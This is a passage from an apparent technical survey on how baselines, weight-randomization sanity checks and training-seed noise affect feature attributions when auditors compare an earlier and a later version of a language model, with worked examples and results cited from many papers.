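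Padding tokens fill short texts up to a common length, and a separate setting, the attention mask, normally hides them from the model. A baseline of visible padding is therefore unfamiliar to the model too. Some developers add a padding token only when they fine-tune, so the base model may have no trained embedding for it. Researchers may also overlook the choice of baseline when the software sets it by default. For one of its methods, *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) replaces every token's ID with 0. That ID is the exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, and in Llama 2's it is the unknown token, which stands for text the vocabulary can't represent.

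A mask token is a suitable baseline for models trained to fill in blanks, such as BERT and RoBERTa, because they learned to treat it as a word whose identity is hidden. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as the baseline for a diffusion language model, which is also trained to predict masked tokens, and argues that autoregressive models have no learned equivalent.

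Deletion leaves only real words, but it shortens the text and moves later words to new positions. It also relies on the rest of the sentence keeping its meaning. Deleting "not" from "I do not have a headache" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and deleting "have" leaves an ungrammatical one.

The average embedding is the mean of all the vectors in the vocabulary. Using it as a baseline assumes that this mean behaves like an unspecified word, although the model may never have received a vector close to it.

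The last approach replaces the word with many alternatives and averages the results. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats an absent prompt token as one that could have been any token in the vocabulary. It is hard to decide how much weight to give each alternative. Sarpong and Commey distinguish marginal values, which are drawn without regard to the rest of the input, from conditional values, which are drawn to fit it. In "I have a mild headache", marginal sampling could replace "mild" with "Tuesday", while conditional sampling would favour words like "bad" or "slight". The two approaches are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent, but the words in a sentence depend on one another.

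### When the baseline suits only one of the models

Comparing models adds a problem because training can change how a model responds to the placeholder itself. Suppose two versions give the same output for every prompt a user could write, but respond differently to zero embeddings. Under occlusion, a word's delta attribution is the change in output between versions on the full prompt, minus the change on the prompt with that word replaced. The change on the full prompt is zero, so the delta attribution comes entirely from the prompt containing a zero vector. If the later model's output is 1 higher whenever any embedding is zero, every word gets a delta attribution of −1, and an auditor might conclude that the model had come to rely less on the entire prompt.

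Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this kind of distortion in single models. One of their classifiers detected a tumour in a brain scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out parts of the image away from the tumour. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on ordinary inputs, $x$, and on inputs with features removed at random, $x'$:

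$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\;\big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\Big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class frequencies match. An auditor can calculate this for both versions of a model. If the results differ much, the placeholder affects the two versions differently.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) reports a related and very large difference between two versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned one version to classify texts in a particular dataset, and the other was Google's standard instruction-tuned release. For each version, they computed the negative log-likelihood of 200 unaltered texts, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability, and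 set a threshold at the 99th percentile. They then replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in each text, starting with those that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted how many of the altered texts exceeded that version's threshold.

For sentences from film reviews, these were the shares over the threshold, averaged over the five levels of replacement. Each range covers six attribution methods:

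| Replacement | Task-fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Token hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Fluent text from an editor model | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |

The editors in the last row were three other language models, which Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh had trained to fill the gaps with text that would change the classification. The pattern was similar for news articles. The unknown token pushed at least 98% of texts over the instruction-tuned version's threshold and at most 3.8% over the other version's.

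The placeholders may not have been neutral for the task-fine-tuned version, despite the low percentages. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh think training on one narrow task weakens the general knowledge of language that makes odd text stand out. The thresholds also differ between versions, so a version whose likelihoods vary widely on normal sentences would rarely flag anything.

The study is limited as evidence about alignment audits because neither version was trained from the other, and the comparison left out the pretrained model behind them. The percentages also measure the likelihood of the text, so they don't show how far off any attribution was. They do show that the same placeholder can be ordinary for one model and extreme for a closely related one.

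Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the attribution methods by how few of the top-scoring tokens they had to replace before the classification changed. For the task-fine-tuned version, the rankings were similar whichever replacement they used, but for the instruction-tuned version, only the rankings from the three editors agreed well with one another.

### Input shifts and image baselines

Research on images had already exposed the baseline's influence. For *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans and colleagues made their second digit network by adding a constant $m$ to every image and adjusting the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

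$$w^\top(x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

Everything after the first layer is therefore identical. The black-image baseline works when $m$ shifts all pixels equally. It failed when $m$ was a checkerboard because the baseline was still a single uniform shade, so the checkerboard appeared in the attribution. For gradient times input, another shift was designed from a drawing of a cat to make the cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

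Auditors of language models can use the same construction to test a baseline with little compute. They copy the earlier model, add a fixed vector $m$ to all the copy's token embeddings, and make the copy subtract $m$ before any other computation. The copy behaves exactly like the original, so every delta attribution between the two should be zero. With a zero-embedding baseline it usually won't be, because a zero vector in the copy corresponds to $-m$ in the original. The average embedding passes the test because it also shifts by $m$. The test matters most when fine-tuning has updated the embedding table. If the table stayed frozen, the zero vector at least has the same position relative to the token embeddings in both models.

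Sturmfels and colleagues looked for better image baselines, including blurred copies, random noise and other images from the training data. They judged each baseline by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how quickly the network's output for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise mostly did best, though the researchers did not name a winner. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, so the test seems to favour baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it removes them.

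The choice of baseline still matters in recent work on images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports how well integrated gradients ranked pixels in 500 images, using a score where higher is better. The score was 0.156 when the baseline was an image of zeros, 0.272 when it was the average colour and 0.304 when it was a blurred copy.

### How much the baseline matters for text

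The results for language models are more mixed. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines for integrated gradients. They tested a version of RoBERTa that rates how goal-directed a text is, using about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four sources. They checked whether removing the top-scoring words changed the rating and whether keeping only those words preserved it. The choice of baseline made little difference on either test.

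The mask token was consistently the worst of the four baselines. This is surprising, because RoBERTa's original training taught it to treat that token as a missing word. Later training for the rating task may have changed how the model responded to it, but the experiment didn't test this. Aghababaei and colleagues preferred the zero embedding, partly because the model's output on it was usually closest to zero. With padding and average embeddings, the output on the baseline depended heavily on the length of the text.

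These results are only partly reassuring. The tests average over many texts, so two baselines can perform similarly overall while giving quite different scores to the word an auditor cares about. The tests also evaluate one model at a time. Changing the baseline might shift each model's attributions only slightly, but that shift could still be large compared with the difference between the two models' attributions.

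*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports another case in which the choice of baseline mattered little. Attribution scores ranked the connections between components of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to classify sentiment. Replacing input words with "neutral", "blank" or "abc" gave rankings that correlated strongly with those from replacing them with a mask token.

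*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models when the baseline is all zeros. Part of the straight line from zeros to the prompt runs through vectors unlike anything in training, and the gradients there distort the average. This can happen even if the model's output at the baseline looks reasonable.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that the choice of replacement can also reverse whether an explanation is judged good or bad. For seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens in a text, removed or replaced the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping a random 20%. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention-based explanation beat random choices 86.4% of the time when they deleted the other tokens.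 When they replaced those tokens with words from other examples, it did so only 42.6% of the time, worse than chance. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the two figures were almost identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%.

In Basu and Chakraborty's tests of 28 combinations of model and task, switching the replacement moved five across their 55% threshold for positive evidence. In a smaller test on GPT-2, the win rate was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either unknown or padding tokens. They varied the replacement in the test, not the baseline inside an attribution method, but occlusion uses the same operation to produce its scores. An auditor who validates two models' explanations with only one replacement could therefore judge one good and the other bad, when a second replacement would reverse that result.

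### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest precaution is to run the audit with several baselines. In the linear example, the change for feature 1 ranges from −2 to +2 across the three baselines. The change for feature 2 is +1 each time, but only because the second coordinate of every baseline is 0. A baseline of $(0, 2)$ would have given −1. Agreement is therefore more convincing when the baselines are more varied. Zero, padding and average embeddings may all be unfamiliar to an autoregressive model and could mislead in the same way. When baselines disagree, the result depends on the choice of baseline, and the auditor still has to decide which one is relevant.

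Averaging over sampled baselines avoids relying on a single arbitrary reference. Expected gradients does this by drawing baselines $x'$ from a collection $D$, such as the training data, and points $\alpha$ along the line from each baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

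According to the review of earlier work in *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over sampled baselines makes explanations more stable in practice. But an average can hide a change. If half of the sampled baselines in the linear example are $(0, 0)$ and half are $(2, 0)$, the delta attributions of +2 and −2 for feature 1 cancel, and the audit shows no change in a feature whose weight tripled. Checking the spread as well as the mean would reveal the change.

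The auditor also has to choose the collection of text that baseline samples come from. Web text is typical for a base model and chat requests are typical for an aligned one, so neither is neutral. Letting each model supply its own probabilities for the missing word would suit both models, but the two sets of scores would then use different baselines, and a difference between them could come partly from the baselines. Using the same samples for both models at least prevents random variation in sampling from creating a difference.

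Sampling introduces numerical error too. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used expected gradients to explain how uncertain a language-model classifier was about an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In four synthetic cases with other prompts as baselines, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of the tokens, but the sum of the scores still missed its required total by a median of 0.065, against a tolerance of 0.01. With a zero-embedding baseline, the median error was 0.64. A delta attribution smaller than these errors would mean little, even if the ranking looked stable.

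With a realistic counterfactual prompt as the baseline, the auditor can compare "I have a mild headache" with "I have a severe headache", which measures the effect of "mild" relative to "severe" rather than to nothing. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses paired prompts this way to run integrated gradients on a model's internal components, and the same calculation works for input embeddings. Shared words in the same positions get a score of zero, so the whole difference in the model's output is attributed to the words that changed. The result applies only to that pair, and comparing "mild" with "throbbing" might give a different one. Integrated gradients also still evaluates the model at points between the two prompts, which are blends of embeddings that no text contains.

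Prompts of different lengths are also a problem, because integrated gradients requires a baseline vector for each input vector. In the same four synthetic cases, Achara and colleagues compared a question containing a test result with a version that left it out. They fitted the shorter version to the longer one by lining up the shared text and padding the gaps, which sometimes dropped or repeated tokens. In one case, the model's uncertainty with the test result was 0.479 lower than with the original shorter version, but 0.003 higher than with the fitted version. The integrated-gradients scores added up almost exactly to 0.003, so they passed the completeness check even though they no longer explained the drop in uncertainty. Across the four cases, fitting changed the difference by between 0.20 and 0.54.

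Running the model on both the original counterfactual and its fitted version reveals this problem before any attribution is computed. An audit needs this check for both models, since padding may disturb one more than the other. For a fixed baseline such as zeros, the equivalent check is reporting both models' outputs on the baseline, which takes one extra run per model.

If the two outputs differ, the auditor knows that the baseline matters but not how to correct each word's score. Sridhar and colleagues propose adjusting a model's outputs with a small linear layer, trained so that the prediction on an input with missing features matches the one on the complete input. Fitting such a layer to each version of a model could reduce the bias, but the auditor would then be explaining two adjusted models rather than the originals. The adjustment might also remove part of a real change, because the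 layer is trained to keep the answer the same when words are missing.

The individual scores can be wrong even if the two outputs match. The models may diverge halfway between the baseline and the prompt, and errors in different words' scores can cancel in the sum.

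## Whether attributions respond to a model's weights

Choosing a good baseline only helps if the attribution scores depend on the model. An edge detector, for instance, marks the outlines in a photograph without using a model. If an auditor treated its output as attribution scores, the earlier and later models would get the same scores, so every delta attribution would be zero whatever the training had done. An audit should therefore start by testing whether the attribution method responds to the weights.

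### The 2018 randomization tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attributions respond to a network's weights by replacing its learned weights with random numbers. A saliency map is a set of attribution scores for an image, displayed as another image. They used Inception v3, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection, and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

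The cascading test gave the output layer new random weights and recomputed the attributions. It then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on to the bottom of the network, which took 17 steps for Inception. A second test randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to find which layers a method depends on.

In a third test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network on them until it was more than 95% accurate on the training images. It could do this only by memorization, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its attributions with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If an attribution method gave matching results for both networks, it could not be explaining how images relate to labels.

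The researchers measured similarity in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores, one using signed scores and the other using their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch using means, variances and covariance. The fourth was the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarize the directions of edges. When they compared real attributions with Gaussian noise, all four measures had absolute values below 0.005.

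Plain gradients passed the tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, failed the weight tests, and so did guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. On every network, the maps from these two methods stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. For a network that estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave practically the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

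Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the weights in several blocks of Inception were randomized, the attribution maps still showed a recognizable outline of a bird, and the rank correlation between the original and new absolute scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

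Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient passes back through them:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;R^{l+1}$$

Here $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above and $f^l$ is the unit's activation. The unit passes the signal on only if both are positive, so the method discards negative evidence at every layer. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, even in networks with random weights.

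A network with one convolutional layer shows how an image's edges can appear in the attributions without any training. It slides a small filter $w$ across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere. Within a uniform area, all the nearby units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others are not.

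For a long row of pixels that steps from 0 to 1, the filter $(1, -2, 1)$ gives gradients of −1, 2 and −1 around the step and zero elsewhere, if a unit counts as active when its sum is exactly zero. Reversing the filter's signs gives 1, −2 and 1, shifted by one pixel. The gradient values depend on the weights, but both filters mark the step. In a deep network, the ordinary gradient also carries signed information from the upper layers. Guided backpropagation loses much of this information, which probably explains why randomizing those layers has so little effect on its attributions.

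### Discarded signs and shared zeros

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) defended integrated gradients against an early version of the results. Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score exactly zero in any network, and the shared zeros inflate the rank correlation of absolute scores. Two unrelated random vectors that share zeros in only half their positions have a correlation above 0.8.

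Leaving out the black pixels reduced the correlation between the trained and randomized networks to about 0.4. The remaining correlation arose because the factor $x - x'$ in integrated gradients is the same for both networks. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. Restoring the signs reduced the correlation between the two networks' scores to zero.

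An audit that subtracts signed scores avoids most of this problem, but it can return if the auditor compares only absolute scores or lists of top-ranked words. Chat-template tokens that appear in both the prompt and the baseline are equivalent to black pixels, so the auditor should leave them out of any correlation. *Jacobian Scopes* describes another source of similarity. In language models, integrated gradients scores can concentrate on the first few tokens, because models tend to attend heavily to them. If this happens in both versions of a model, their scores will be similar even if training changed how the model uses the rest of the prompt.

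The choice of similarity measure can even decide whether a method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares attributions for 28 images before and after complete randomization of a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Token Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
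| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

Chance would give an overlap of about 0.10. RISE, which scores patches by hiding random parts of the image, ranks them in an order unrelated to the original, even though cosine similarity suggests that it ignores the weights entirely. Cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two smooth maps of mostly positive scores, so it can miss a complete change in the order of the patches.

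### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the tasks were partly to blame for the failures. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct. They proposed averaging the effect of training over several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

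$S$ is the attribution map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. Each bracket is a delta attribution with an untrained network as the earlier model.

They then designed tasks where the right map was known. In one task, some digit images also contained a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map resembled a random network's map.

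Another task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18 until it was about 77% accurate. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both photographs before fine-tuning, as they did in a random network, and only the relevant photograph afterward.

This experiment compares a network before and after fine-tuning, as an auditor would, and guided backpropagation detected the change despite having failed the 2018 tests. But the fine-tuning taught the network an entirely new task, and the evidence is a set of example maps without a measured success rate. The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but this doesn't make it safe for audits, because the 2018 results show that it can also miss the loss of everything a network has learned.

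### What survives randomization from the top down

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the randomization tests gave different results from another way of judging attributions. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on the blurring test than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

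The randomization tests favor noisy methods. A low SSIM or rank correlation between two attribution maps counts as a pass, whatever made the maps differ. A method that returned new random numbers every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. In an audit, it would produce a large delta attribution between two identical models.

The other reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's computation in place. Binder and colleagues write the network as $g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$, where $\phi$ is the part that keeps its trained weights and $\theta_R$ are the random weights above it. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output can't either, so a good attribution method should give that pixel a low score before and after randomization. In their example images, a lake surface and grass stayed irrelevant for this reason.

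Large activations in the intact layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, and every activation in the first is at least five times as large as any in the second. The paper proves that if the layer above has random weights and the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's contribution exceeds it at most about 6% of the time.

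Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues approximate such a network as

$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x),$$

where $B$ doesn't depend on the random weights. When they randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 image classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. An accurate attribution should also stay similar in that case.

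Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so the same reasoning applies to language models. If a base model and its aligned version have very similar attributions, the method may be insensitive to the weights, or training may have left most of the computation unchanged. Subtracting the two attributions helps when the method is linear in the model, because the attribution of an unchanged part such as $B$ cancels out of the delta.

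Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can serve as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect an attribution, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The test still catches some failures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the last three feed-forward layers of the image network VGG16 left the ranking of scores from a method called SplitLRP almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Some similarity is expected, but an auditor using this method could completely miss training that changed only those layers.

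### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, a smooth version, averages each model's attributions over about 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between attribution methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

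The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures how much more complex the attributions become when every weight is random:

$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the attributions before and after randomization, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain-gradient methods that had beaten it in 2018. No method ranked first on all the networks and datasets. Every method's attributions changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test.

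The efficient version is less useful for comparing two trained models, because a histogram doesn't record which feature has which score. If training swapped the scores of "mild" and "headache", the entropy would stay the same.

Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests. They added small and large amounts of noise to the inputs or weights and checked whether each test gave consistent results. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the efficient one between 0.55 and 0.74. The small weight changes resemble fine-tuning more than full randomization does, but the aim was for a test's result to stay the same after them. The evaluation therefore doesn't show whether attributions respond to small changes that matter, which an auditor needs to know.

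Attribution methods can also pass a randomization test only because the randomized network has stopped responding to its input. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully randomized ResNet-50 no longer depended on which regions of the image were visible, so LIME and a version of SHAP gave every region the same score. The paper counts this as zero similarity by convention, so both methods pass.

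Comparing a trained model with several random networks is more informative. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a weather-forecasting model and to five copies with different random weights. The random copies' attributions were always more similar to one another than to the trained model's. The similarity among random copies shows how much agreement comes from the input and the architecture alone, so training had clearly changed the attributions here.

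### Tests on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the weight and label tests on images and text. Their text model was BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They ran integrated gradients with and without the multiplier $x - x'$.

For images, the multiplier carried the picture's outline into the map, and SSIM between the original and randomized maps was almost twice as high with it as without it. For text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier, so the method responded to the weights in both cases. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that the positive and negative products largely cancel when summed into a token's score, which removes most of the structure the multiplier would otherwise carry over.

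This is encouraging for language-model audits, but the detailed results cover one sentence and a set of ten. Short sentences also make correlations unreliable. When two rankings of $n$ words are unrelated, their Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. That is 0.45 for a six-word sentence like "it is such a fantastic movie", so one moderately high or low correlation is weak evidence of whether two rankings are related. The study's correlations did vary more for text than for images.

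Work on larger language models has mostly used random weights to check other kinds of explanation. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) examines internal features that seem to control rhyme in language models. Changing these features raised the target word's probability, but not in the three control models with random weights or the three with shuffled weights. Because this test changes internal features, it doesn't show whether input attributions would pass a similar control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that sparse autoencoders can do much worse on such a control.

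In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) show how easily a random language model can produce apparent findings. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with sentiment, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted sentiment better than chance. They recommend comparing every finding with results from a random network, but call this "a very low bar".

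### Why passing is not enough for an alignment audit

Randomizing a model's weights destroys everything it has learned, while fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly and leaves most abilities intact. An attribution method can respond to randomization but miss the changes from fine-tuning.

The refusal model from earlier shows how. Let the output be

$$f = ax_1 + bx_2 + cx_1x_2,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the weights. The earlier model averages the two phrases, with weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and the later one requires both, with weights $(0, 0, 1)$. At the input $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the two phrases scores of $a + c/2$ and $b + c/2$. Random values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ will almost always change these scores, so the method passes the randomization test. Yet both scores are 0.5 before and after this particular training change, because the increase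 in $c$ exactly offsets the decreases in $a$ and $b$.

The size of the change also matters. Suppose the score for "mild" varies by about 0.1 from run to run because the method samples its baselines. If randomization lowers the score from 1 to 0, the change is unmistakable, but the method will probably miss a rise from 1 to 1.05 caused by fine-tuning.

A similarity measure that covers the whole prompt can also miss a change in one word. If all 200 tokens in a prompt score 1 before training, and one of them scores 3 afterwards, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is still 0.99. Randomization affects nearly every score at once, so the test results are not evidence that such a measure would detect a narrow change.

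### A graded test

One remedy, which remains a proposal, is to test the method on a series of models between the earlier and later versions:

$$\theta_\lambda = \theta_A + \lambda(\theta_B - \theta_A), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

$\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the earlier model ($\lambda = 0$) and the later model ($\lambda = 1$). The auditor keeps the prompt, target output and baseline fixed and computes the attributions at perhaps ten values of $\lambda$. At each value, the auditor also edits the word of interest and records how much the output changes, which gives a direct measure of the word's effect to compare with its attribution score.

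In the refusal example, the integrated-gradients scores would stay at 0.5 for every $\lambda$. Removing the second phrase would lower the output by 0.5 in the earlier model and by 1 in the later one, with the drop growing steadily in between, so integrated gradients can't detect this change. Occlusion scores would match the drops exactly, but only because the two are the same calculation when the edit matches the baseline. Testing occlusion properly requires a different edit, such as replacing the phrase with a synonym or an opposite.

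Repeating the attribution at each step shows how large a change must be to stand out from random variation. If a word's score changes clearly only when $\lambda$ is above 0.6, the method would probably miss a similar training change half as strong. The auditor can also move the earlier model's weights in random directions, layer by layer, by the same distance as training did. If the scores change just as much, a delta attribution of that size is weak evidence that the model learned anything in particular.

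The test requires access to both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same architecture and vocabulary. The intermediate models may also behave strangely, since no training produced them. An abrupt change in attributions at $\lambda = 0.5$ could occur because the model at that point no longer works, so the auditor should check at every step that the model still predicts ordinary text well.

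## How much attributions vary when nothing relevant has changed

Even a method that responds to a model's weights can give different scores when someone retrains the model, rewords the prompt or reruns the calculation. An auditor therefore needs to know the noise floor, which is how much attributions differ when nothing relevant to the audit has changed.

Which changes are relevant depends on the claim. If the claim is about how two particular saved models differ, the only noise comes from calculating the attributions, because the models' weights are fixed. If the claim is that training on harmful medical advice makes models give more weight to "mild", random variation between training runs is noise too, because another run on the same data might have raised the score of a different word.

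### Training with a different seed

The random seed determines details of training such as the order of the examples and which units dropout switches off at each step. Comparing attributions across models that differ only in their seeds measures how much the seed contributes to the noise floor.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news from opinion articles. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. They used LRP to explain the models' predictions for two short news texts. Explanations from different seeds correlated at only 0.12 to 0.18 for one text and 0.34 to 0.47 for the other, depending on which group of models they compared. For one article, high scores fell mainly on punctuation and conjunctions with two seeds, and on nouns such as "parties" and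 "government" with a third. An auditor who compared the second model with the third might report a shift toward political content, although only the seed had changed.

How much attributions vary between training seeds depends heavily on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per task. In one task, the two classes of ten-word sentences differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James", and the explanations were almost identical across seeds. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, each explanation for that class correlated at about 0.7 with the average of the others. An average is less noisy than a single explanation, so the correlation between two individual models would be lower, at about 0.5 if their variations are independent.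 Prompts that an aligned model refuses because of their overall tone may be more like this second case, since no single word decides the answer.

*Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) reports intermediate agreement between attributions. Its models predicted from an exam question's text whether it favours one group of students over another. Two DeBERTa language models trained with different seeds predicted equally well, and their SHAP scores for individual tokens correlated at 0.66. The correlation was 0.60 for a second pair, trained to predict categories.

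In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine copies of a speech model for each task and reached at least 99% accuracy. They measured how much the top-scoring 20% of the input overlapped between copies, which would be about 20% by chance. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% on most tasks. LIME was usually barely above chance. On recognizing spoken commands, agreement rose considerably when the researchers scored whole words by removing them from the audio, but adding up fine-grained scores within each word did not have the same effect. This suggests that an auditor interested in a phrase should remove the phrase as a unit.

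In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 models for each of three sources of randomness (initial weights, data order and dropout), holding the other two fixed. Initial weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features on tabular data, while the three sources differed less on images. Alignment training starts from pretrained weights, so it may avoid much of the variation from initialization, but these experiments used small networks and did not test that.

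Changing the sample of training data has a similar effect. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained classifiers to distinguish two types of leukaemia from 7,129 gene measurements on 72 patients. Three different divisions of the data into training and test sets all gave perfect test scores, but the three highest-ranked genes varied substantially. Their remedy is to resample the data, refit the model many times and score feature $j$ by

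$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}.$$

The score for feature $j$ is based on the sum of its absolute SHAP values over all examples, computed for each refit. $P_{0j}$ is the probability that this total is zero, $m_j$ is its median when it is not zero, and $s_j$ is its standard deviation. A feature scores highly if models use it often, strongly and consistently. In a simulation with ten real signals among 1,000 features, a single SHAP run gave the strongest signal a score of zero. Ten refits ranked that signal second and put eight of the ten signals in the top twelve, as many as 1,000 refits did.

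An auditor could refit both versions of a model in the same way but would have to keep the signs of the attributions. RoSHAP uses absolute values, so a delta attribution that was positive in half the runs and negative in the other half could still look strong.

### Rewording the prompt

Research on small input changes began with images. According to Apicella and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) called an explanation fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same and gets the same prediction but a substantially different explanation. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, express fragility for gradients as the smallest $\delta$ that satisfies

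$$\|\nabla_x f(x) - \nabla_{x'} f(x')\| \le \delta$$

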